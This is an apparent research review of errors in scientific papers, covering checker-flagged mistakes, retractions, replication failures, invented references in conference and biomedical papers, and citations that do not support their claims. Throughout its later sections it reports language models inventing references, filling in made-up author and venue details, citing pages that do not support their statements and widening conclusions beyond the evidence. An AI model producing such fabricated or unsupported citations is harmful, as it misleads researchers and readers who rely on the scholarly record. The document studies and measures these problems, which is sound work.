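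NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024–25, which gave the checker more text to find mistakes in. When Bianchi and colleagues reran it on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, both the number of flags and the share of papers with a substantive flag still increased. Longer appendices therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the first ten pages could also contain more formulas and results than they used to.

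Reviewers have also had much more to read. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) count 17,051 submissions to ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (another large machine-learning conference) in 2020, and estimate 73,883 for 2026. Rushed authors and overloaded reviewers could produce the same trend without AI, although AI may be one reason submissions have grown.

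The checker may also work better on recent papers. Bianchi and colleagues report one precision figure for all years, so part of the trend could come from a change in how often the checker raises false alarms or misses mistakes. They also did not record which authors used AI. A study that did would still have to separate two opposite effects, because a model can introduce some errors, such as a faulty derivation, and catch others, such as a wrong sign.

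The increase in faulty references is more consistent with AI use. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 0.76% to 0.98% of papers at AI and security conferences had invalid citations each year from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The researchers caution that their data do not establish the cause.

### Errors that led to corrections and withdrawals

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers, built to study errors with serious consequences. Authors published errata for 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

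So 35% of the cases are retractions, but this figure depends heavily on how the researchers built the collection. They took cases from a list of papers withdrawn from arXiv and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers. All the withdrawn papers count as retractions, so a different mix of the two sources would give a different percentage.

The types of error also reflect how the errors were selected. SPOT has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures, but only two errors in the setup of an experiment. Son and colleagues had removed many duplicated figures to stop them from dominating. They also required each error to be visible in the paper itself and admitted by its authors, and an experiment that nobody ran would rarely meet both conditions.

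Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) gathered over 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024 into a dataset called WithdrarXiv, and used GPT-4 to sort the comments explaining the withdrawals. The most common reason was a critical error, with 6,018 cases or about 40%. In another 3,143 cases the work was incomplete, and in 2,843 the work had become part of another publication. Plagiarism accounted for only 136. In a typical comment about a critical error, an author reports a "fatal mistake" on page 7, where they had claimed that a convergent integral diverges.

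With about 2.5 million papers on arXiv, 6,018 withdrawals amount to roughly one paper in 400. Rao and colleagues give much higher withdrawal rates for some fields, such as 8.0% in differential geometry, which are hard to reconcile with the overall numbers. The true share of arXiv papers with an invalidating error is surely higher than one in 400, because withdrawal is voluntary and many authors never learn of the error or leave the paper up anyway. But some of the 6,018 may have had errors that a more patient author could have repaired, and the withdrawal comments are often too vague to tell. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) filtered the same cases for comments that clearly specify the error, which left 1,225.

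Counting withdrawals also misses errors that authors fixed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had repaired a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition in a later arXiv version. The researchers stopped at 100, so the collection doesn't show how common such repairs are.

Authors fix many more errors before anyone else sees the paper. Jayaram and colleagues let authors run an AI reviewer on drafts for ICML and for STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents said the reviewer had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. The share was 35.4% among 733 ICML respondents, perhaps because ICML papers treat theory less rigorously.

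The repairs varied widely in size. Jason Li, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a technical error as "easily fixable", but writing out the correction took two hours. Another author had missed an "embarrassingly simple" bug for months and had to change or add seven to eight pages of technical material. Both errors were in drafts, so neither would have led to a retraction or erratum. The survey probably overstates how common such errors are, since the responses cover at most 18% of the more than 4,700 submissions the tool reviewed, and authors it had saved from a mistake had more reason to answer. Some of the drafts were probably AI-assisted too, so the percentages aren't a baseline for purely human work.

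### Retractions for honest error

The share of journal retractions attributed to honest error varies widely between studies, so retractions may not be a better measure. Of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, Nath and colleagues attributed 61.8% to honest error, according to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. Other studies give 21.5% (*Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*), 14.9% (*Retractions in Rheumatology*) and 6.1% (*Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*).

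Honest errors make up a smaller share of retractions when journals discover more fraud, so a low share doesn't mean that honest errors are rare. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted papers in bulk over compromised peer review, and these made up 247 of that year's 254 nursing retractions. Without the Hindawi papers, misconduct accounts for 66.9% of all nursing retractions instead of 87.3%.

Studies also differ in what they label an error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) lists "errors or unreliable results" as a reason for 27% of 12,651 retractions, but unreliable results can include fabricated ones. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* examined the retraction notices for 2,906 research articles that a database had filed under "error". Only 464 of the articles (16%) were retracted by their own authors with honest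 error as the only stated reason.

Retraction rates vary widely by publisher, from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi (Oppenlaender, 2026, *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". One incident accounts for 98.3% of its 354 retractions, so its record contains almost no information about how often ordinary errors invalidate a computer science paper.

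If a fifth of Elsevier's retractions were for honest errors, fewer than one paper in 10,000 would have been retracted for that reason. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in about one machine-learning paper in four. The fields differ, but most of the gap probably arises because the two measures count different things. The checker counts many mistakes that leave the central claim intact, while journals retract only when someone notices a problem, reports it and persuades an editor to act.

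### Results that fail when others redo the analysis

A more direct approach is to redo the analysis in published papers. A project led by the Institute for Replication did this for 110 economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, and published the findings in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). Most of these papers predate the heavy use of language models, so they provide one of the better baselines for errors in human-written papers.

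Using the original data and code, the teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. The other 15% includes papers with missing data or code, so it isn't a rate of wrong results. When the teams tried other reasonable choices, such as different control variables or a different outcome measure, 72% of the estimates that were originally statistically significant remained significant and kept the same sign.

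Only 3.6% of papers kept all their significant results, and the average paper lost significance in 29% of the tests. But in a comparison of 86 studies, only three lost all the significant results they had reported. Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) quotes an earlier abstract of the project, which reports coding errors in about 25% of studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

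This is the clearest evidence that errors are common and complete failures are rare, but the two figures measure different things. An estimate can lose significance because the teams made another defensible choice, even if the original authors made no error. A paper can also lose the result it is cited for but keep a minor significant one, so three in 86 may understate how often a central claim failed. The journals all require authors to share data and code, which probably makes these papers more reliable than most.

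Most of the confirmed mistakes in published machine learning papers are local and don't invalidate the main conclusions, but nobody has measured how many papers contain at least one mistake that does. A useful estimate would require experts to examine a random sample of papers together with their code and data.

The ERROR project comes closest to measuring how many errors published papers contain and how many overturn the result. It pays experts to look for errors in highly cited papers. The University of Zurich's *ERЯOR* lists estimating how common errors are among the project's goals, and notes that people now discover most errors by chance. *The ERROR project* reports four published reviews, one of which found a major error that affects a core conclusion. The organisers plan about 100 reviews. Four are far too few for an estimate, and because authors must consent to a review, even 100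 might miss the papers whose authors have the most to hide.

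## References that do not exist

An invented reference is a bibliography entry that matches no real publication. An entry with the wrong year, venue or author is a different defect, because readers can still use it to find a real work. Authors can delete an invented entry in seconds, but their paper may rely on what the nonexistent work supposedly showed.

### Wrong details and invented works

Some entries that look invented turn out, after a careful search, to refer to real papers by the wrong title. *GhostCite* describes a 2021 paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane. No paper has that title, but the two researchers published one on the subject, with a much longer title, at the conference the entry names. Sixteen papers cite another paper, on a method called AugMix, by the same wrong title, probably because the website OpenReview supplied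 that title to anyone who clicked its "cite" button.

A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, but *GhostCite* found no record of the cited work in any major database.

The hard cases mix real and invented details. *Testing Our Foundations* quotes an entry that gives the correct title, venue and identifier of a real paper on AI code generation but lists as its authors three prominent scholars who didn't write it. İlter calls such mixtures chimeric references. One has the correct arXiv identifier for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but its authors are made up and its title ends in "with GPT-4".

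An entry can sensibly be treated as correctable if it still identifies one work that the authors could have meant. Otherwise, they have nothing to correct it to. The audits differ on which entries they count as correctable, which is one reason their rates differ.

### How a language model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. The names, venues and vocabulary of a field are likely continuations, so the model can produce a well-formed entry for a paper it has no record of. Training can make this worse. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training on human feedback can reward a confident answer over "I don't know".

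Models cite works more accurately when those works appear often in their training data. *GhostCite* asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The references that recurred most across runs were to famous papers such as U-Net, on image analysis. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Each model's overall share ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test may not have activated their full search tools, so these rates are weak evidence about a current model that looks papers up.

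Models rarely give references unless asked. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for any. An author who half remembers a paper might ask for the complete reference, recalling only that Greg Durrett co-wrote something called MuSR. A model will often fill in every field, making up any details it lacks.

An entry for MuSR in a NeurIPS 2025 paper's reference list looks like the result of such a request, though nobody has established how the authors produced it. Ansari (2026) explains in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that MuSR is a real paper, but that the entry omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who didn't write it, and gives the wrong conference and year.

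Authors can also copy an invented reference from another source. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on attacking chatbots, supposedly from a 2024 conference. At least two real papers cite it. Ansari traced another invented reference to the first version of an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there, but the authors who cited it could equally have copied it themselves.

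Such entries get into print through careless copying, whatever their origin. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting bibliography entries without checking them. Non-existent references also predate ChatGPT. A paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference cites an article from another conference's proceedings, which contain no such article. A single non-existent reference therefore doesn't prove that the authors used AI.

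### One hundred cases from NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari sorted the references by their most obvious fault.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | A power-systems article credited to people who wrote a different paper together that year |
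| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | An entry on few-shot learning whose arXiv identifier belongs to an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An entry by "Firstname Lastname" with a link "to be updated" |
| Plausible title for a real author | 1 | An article that Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work, could have written but didn't |

Some of the 27 mixed cases, including MuSR, are real papers with wrong details, so the number of works that don't exist is below 100.

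Ansari also gave each reference a secondary type and reports that all 100 combine several kinds of deception. The procedure guaranteed that result by requiring a secondary type for every case. Another 29 references had a real identifier as their secondary feature, which brings the total with real identifiers to 33. A reader who clicks the link in one of these references will see a genuine paper, and will notice the problem only by comparing its title and authors with the entry.

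Wholly invented references made up a smaller share of cases in other audits. They were 13 of the 30 cases in *Testing Our Foundations*, and the other 17 attached at least some false authors to a real title. İlter found nine chimeric references and only four with no traceable source. These samples are small, and a checker that searches for missing works tends to find wholly invented references more easily than chimeric ones.

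### Audits of journals and preprints

The *Lancet* audit appeared as a letter in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, their automated system checked 97.1 million references and found the 4,046 invented ones.

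Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Topaz's team also found that invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. One paper in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the 2026 figure averages about 1.6 invented references per affected paper, up from roughly 1.1 in 2023. The share of papers affected also rose.

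In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of references language models invented, without deciding whether any particular one is invented. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Some had no match even before language models, usually because software had garbled the title or the databases didn't cover the source. The researchers treated that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. If 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had none afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4%.

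By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued until December.

Subtracting a baseline removes matching errors that stay constant over time, but other changes could explain part of the excess. For example, databases may be slow to list the newest works, which recent papers cite most. Two findings support the link with AI. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as it did in the *Lancet* audit, which used a different method.

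Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore have mostly real references, so a reviewer who looks up three at random will usually find all three.

### Audits of computer science conferences

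Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked by hand. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the six meetings, 3.7% of papers were affected. Because they stopped checking a paper after the first confirmed case, the study does not show what share of all references were invented.

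The *GhostCite* audit covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen research assistants checked 2,530 flagged references over about a month and concluded that 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. These defects appeared in 604 papers (1.07%), of which 486 (0.86% of all papers) had at least one untraceable reference.

Russinovich and colleagues used a program called RefChecker to check the references in papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. Some papers listed five or more references that probably do not exist, and even award-winning papers contained such references.

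*Testing Our Foundations* searched computing education papers back to 2021, but all 30 of its confirmed cases date from 2025 or 2026. At the field's Technical Symposium, the count rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

| Audit | Papers | What it counts | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | References with a PubMed number that match no work in any database | 0.36% |
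| GPTZero's scan | NeurIPS 2025 | References its staff judged invented, including some real works with false details | 1.1% |
| *GhostCite* | Eight conferences, 2025 | Untraceable works, and real works under a wrong title | 1.61% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Technical Symposium, 2026 | References with demonstrably made-up details | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three conferences, 2025 | No matching work, or a similar work with at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
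| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Non-existent works, and works with a substantially wrong author list | About 5% have at least two |

### Why the rates differ

Field and date explain part of the spread, but two audits of PubMed Central also produced very different rates. In early 2026, Topaz's team found about 57 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.015% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate from several months earlier is 0.27%, nearly 20 times as high.

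The most likely reason is that the teams checked different sets of references. The *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed gives each article it lists, according to the medical news service HealthDay. An article that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so this step probably removed many of the invented references before the check began. Practical Neurology, a magazine for neurologists, reports that the audit team also estimated how many of its flags were correct but not how many invented references it missed. The audit's rates are therefore best read as minimums, although the upward trend is informative because the method stayed the same.

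The counts also depend on definitions. Zhao and colleagues count only titles that don't exist, so their method would miss a real title with false authors, including all 17 of the mixed cases in *Testing Our Foundations*. At NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero found at least one invented reference in 1.1% of papers, while RefChecker found at least two in about 5%. Definitions don't fully explain this gap, because both counts include real papers with false authors. Either GPTZero missed many invented references or RefChecker flagged many genuine references, and only a comparison of the individual references would show which.

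Checkers sometimes flag genuine references. İlter's rate of 0.14%, given earlier, comes from a corrected version of the study. The first version reported that 17.0% of the references could not be found. The original program read its text from PDF files, which sometimes lose the space between a reference's identifier and the next word. When that happened, the program looked up the two as a single identifier, found nothing and recorded an invented reference. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. None of the 939 references it flagged proved to be invented.

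The same program missed all 13 invented references that İlter later found. Nine of them were in 16 papers from which the program extracted no references.

Even careful studies can flag references that are correct. *GhostCite*'s software flagged 2,530 references, but 1,301 of them turned out to be genuine scholarly works. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 229 of 828 apparent author errors existed only in the publisher's database, and the printed paper was right. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of legitimate references.

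Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. *GhostCite* checked 400 references that its software had accepted and found none invalid, but the true error rate among accepted references could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%. The audit found 739 invalid references in 2.2 million, or 0.03%, so the sample can't rule out that the software missed most of the invalid references.

Invented references also get harder to detect as they spread. Zhao and colleagues treat a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers consistently citing it, so their check can miss an invented reference that enough authors have copied.

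The hand-checked audits of papers from 2025 conferences suggest that 1% to 4% contained at least one invented reference. The true share is probably higher, because the auditors verified the cases they reported but had no reliable way to find the ones they missed.

### How many get corrected

Publishers have corrected very few of these papers. Columbia Nursing reports that 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had received no publisher action, which leaves about 45 that had. But Topaz says in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that none of the mistakes had been corrected or retracted. Both statements can be true if publishers took some other action on those 45 papers, such as issuing an expression of concern. Many of the papers were recent, and their publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit.

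Moderation and journal publication remove some invented references, but most remain. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check bibliographies. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, the researchers also checked the versions published in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

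Corrections are easy to publish in some places. The online ACL archive accepts errata, and Sakai and colleagues want authors to submit them voluntarily instead of facing penalties. The preprint that Ansari identified already had a later version without the invented entry.

### When deleting the reference is enough

The test of dependence described earlier shows whether authors can simply delete the entry.

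Authors can correct a nonexistent reference if it was cited as background. If the invented work was the only support for a sentence, they should remove the reference and either delete the sentence or find a real source for it. Whoever chooses the replacement has to read it, since a real source may not support the claim.

Deleting an invented reference doesn't correct a paper that relies on it for a premise. Suppose a study concludes that patients can safely take a drug once a day, and the only source it cites for the drug's six-hour half-life doesn't exist. With that half-life, (1/2)^4, or about 6%, of a dose would remain after 24 hours, and repeated doses would raise the peak level to 1/(1 − 0.0625), or about 1.07 times that of the first dose. If the half-life is really 12 hours, 25% remains and the peak rises to 1.33 times the first. If a real study has measured a half-life of six hours,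 citing it instead is a one-line correction. If nobody has measured the half-life, the conclusion has no support until someone does.

A baseline raises a similar problem. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 71% and cites a nonexistent paper for the best earlier method's 69%. If the authors ran the earlier method themselves, their own result supports the 69% and only the reference needs fixing. If they took the number from the invented paper, they have to find a real published result on the same test or run a competing method. They could instead delete the comparison and keep those with real methods, but then they can no longer say that their method beats the best earlier one.

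In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, an invented study can change the answer directly. A common method weights each study's effect θᵢ by wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more:

pooled effect = Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σwᵢ)

Suppose four trials report effects of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.10. The pooled effect is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.30, and the treatment appears to work. If the fourth trial doesn't exist, the pooled effect of the other three is 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21, which includes zero. The recalculation takes minutes and needs no new research, but the corrected result no longer supports the finding that the treatment works.

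The authors should first find out where the fourth trial's numbers came from. If they came from a real trial whose reference was garbled, correcting the reference does not change the estimate.

Nobody seems to have counted how many invented references play each of these roles. Most are probably background, because bibliographies contain far more background works than premises, baselines or pooled studies. Topaz's team asks publishers to issue corrections or retractions where invented references compromise a paper's conclusions. Identifying those papers requires reading each sentence that cites an invented reference.

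### Reviews and meta-analyses

A review article has little evidence of its own, so its conclusions rest on the works it cites. If a review says that three studies found a benefit and one of them doesn't exist, the review's result contains an error. An experimental paper would still have its measurements even if half its references did not exist.

Reviews also tend to cite more. İlter's surveys have about 180 checkable references each, while the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined have a median of 39. Few readers will look up 180 entries. If one reference in 1,000 were invented, the earlier formula gives about 16% of papers with 180 references containing at least one, compared with 4% of papers with 39. The formula ignores clustering, however, and in one biomedical paper that Topaz's team examined, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

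Other researchers then reuse the reference lists. As İlter notes, an error in a widely read survey can spread further than one in a single experiment. Topaz says some of the invented references have already appeared in systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and often inform clinical guidelines.

Meta-analyses have a protection against invented references that narrative reviews lack, because someone has to open each study to extract its effect and standard error. If the authors did the extraction properly, an invented trial should never reach the pooled estimate. If one does, and its numbers come from no real trial, the authors have to delete it and check the numbers for every other pooled study against the original articles.

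## Claims that go beyond their sources or data

Looking up a reference shows only that the cited work exists. If the work doesn't support the claim it is cited for, the reference is an unsupported citation. Authors can also draw a conclusion broader than their own data, for example by testing a drug only on adults and recommending it for everyone. To find either defect, someone has to compare the claim with its evidence.

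### How a real source can fail to support a claim

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong citations into nine types, including wrong numbers and wrong names. Four broader types are enough to choose a repair.

| Type | Claim in the citing paper | What the source covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Certain mice have no hACE2, the human protein that lets the COVID-19 virus into cells, in their gut | The gut does contain hACE2, most of it in the colon |
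| Partial support | A high body-mass index goes with heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer | An analysis of heart disease and stroke that doesn't examine cancer |
| Overgeneralisation | Judging the mood of posts is difficult on all social media | Difficulties on Twitter |
| Irrelevance | Organic materials are useful in electronic devices | How male moths respond to the scent of females |

Liu and colleagues made up the Twitter example, but the other three come from published papers. The moth study received thousands of irrelevant citations because of a fault in the system that links article identifiers to articles, so such errors can occur without AI or a careless reader.

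An irrelevant source leaves a claim unsupported, but a contradicting source is evidence that the claim is false. Authors who delete the contradicting reference would be hiding that evidence.

Authors also overgeneralise from their own experiments. To test an AI system that checks papers, *ScientistCrew* (2026) altered sentences to go beyond the evidence. One altered sentence extended a result on one dataset to two, and another described a mechanism as confirmed although nobody had measured it. The alterations left every number unchanged, so comparing the numbers with the logs would not have exposed them.

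### How often human authors misreport their sources

Medical researchers have checked citations by hand since the 1980s. They call any claim attributed to a source a quotation, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so they provide a baseline almost free of AI.

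About half of the errors were major (8.0% of quotations), meaning that the source didn't support the claim at all. For example, one paper claimed that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but its sources never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8% of quotations, such as a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding from an original study.

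Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time, although their earlier estimate of the total error rate was much higher, at 25.4% (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The estimates differ mainly in their denominators. Some studies report how many references they checked but not how many quotations, and authors use each reference 1.56 times on average. If 100 references produce 25 errors, the rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When the researchers recalculated the older estimate per quotation, it fell to 17.0%.

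Individual studies vary widely, and a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. But even the average implies that most medical papers contain a serious misquotation. A paper with 40 references would have about 62 quotations, and at the average rate of 8.0%, about five would be major errors. If errors cluster in certain papers, others would have none, but too few of the studies counted affected papers to show how many. Because these errors are common, an unsupported citation is poor evidence that a language model wrote the text.

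### How often sources support AI-written statements

Early tests found that language models often made statements their sources didn't support. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 medical questions to seven models, all now obsolete, and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. A language model did the checking, and in the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

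More recent studies test deep-research systems, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

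The share of claims supported by the cited pages also fell as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the cited pages were still relevant, so the models were apparently mixing up which page contained which fact.

The scores may be too low, because Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the program could count the others as failures. Scores on other tests are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which sources supported 78% of the claims by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search.

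*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measures invented references and unsupported citations separately. Three agents built on open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) tried to answer unsolved biomedical questions and produced 4,863 citations. Only 0.7% of the cited works didn't exist, so an audit that only looked for invented references would have passed almost all the citations. Of the citations to works that did exist, 15.9% didn't support the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 37.4% supported it fully.

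These percentages depend on the judge, GLM-5.1, which read titles and abstracts. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the unsupported share was 10.6%, and in a small check, people without medical training also flagged fewer citations than GLM-5.1 did. Access to the full text made little difference, with 16.1% unsupported in a sample of 149. The closest figure for human authors is the 8.0% of quotations with major errors. The agents were probably worse than medical authors, but by less than the tenfold or greater gap between some estimates for invented references. No medical experts have yet checked the judges' decisions.

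### Where the support gets lost

A language model can attach a citation to a statement that it didn't take from the cited work. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who studied the internal workings of a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model added a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

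In deep-research systems, information also passes through several agents before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced errors in three open-source systems back to the agents that introduced them. In one, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it. About 31% of those were claims that the agent's notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the agent had used. The tracing method matched people's classification of 50 sentences 76% of the time.

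Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences or excerpts, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62.0% of sentences. *SciZoom* (2026) also found few errors for single documents. Two people checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 papers, and rated 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. An author who asks a model to summarise one paper is probably much less likely to get errors than one who asks it to write a whole literature review.

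Evidence from published papers is much weaker. In *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori used small language models to check 1,994 papers from 2020 to 2024 for paragraphs that were incoherent or didn't match the abstract. The share of papers with at least one such paragraph jumped between 2022 and 2023. But the average number of paragraphs examined per paper also rose, from 17.5 to 21.8, which gave each paper more chances to be flagged. A measure based on the share of flagged paragraphs rose too, though the models matched human labels on only 85 of 100 test cases. The increase may be real, but this method can't establish that AI caused it.

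### Conclusions that are too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied how language models widen scientific claims. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models, and looked for three changes:

- A model drops a quantity, so "most children in the study liked sweets" becomes "children like sweets".
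- It changes the past tense to the present, so "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a finding into advice, so "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did, an increase of 45 percentage points. The increase was 69 points for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 26 for DeepSeek, but at most 20 for the Claude models. Asking for accuracy often made the problem worse. The increase rose from 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek, although it fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

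Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. This ratio compares odds rather than percentages, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

The study measures whether a summary is broader than the original, not whether the broader claim is justified. "The drug reduces pain" may be a fair conclusion from a large, representative trial. Human authors make such claims too, and 54% of the original abstracts across medicine and other sciences contained one. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one reason why summaries become broader. Two leading models interpreted statements without a quantity, such as "children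 like sweets", more broadly than the authors may have intended.

The same thing can happen when authors ask a model to write an abstract from their results. Suppose a method beats the baseline on all five datasets that the authors tried, and the abstract claims that it works on datasets of this kind in general. If the method really works on a share p of such datasets, the chance of five successes in five is

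p⁵

If a method has probability p = 0.55 of succeeding on each dataset, it has about a 5% chance of succeeding on all five, so five successes are weak evidence against a 40% failure rate. Even this calculation assumes that the authors chose the datasets at random and reported every one they tried.

### When changing the source or the sentence is enough

The easiest repair is to replace the source. In one of Jeong's examples, an agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial in its text, so changing the identifier would fully correct the citation.

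If no source supports the whole claim, authors can often narrow the sentence. The paper on body-mass index could remove cancer from its list or cite a study that covers it. Authors who wrote "social media" can change it to "Twitter". These repairs are enough when the sentence is background, or when the weaker conclusion is still worth publishing. For example, a treatment that works in adults under 65 is useful even if nobody has tested it in older people.

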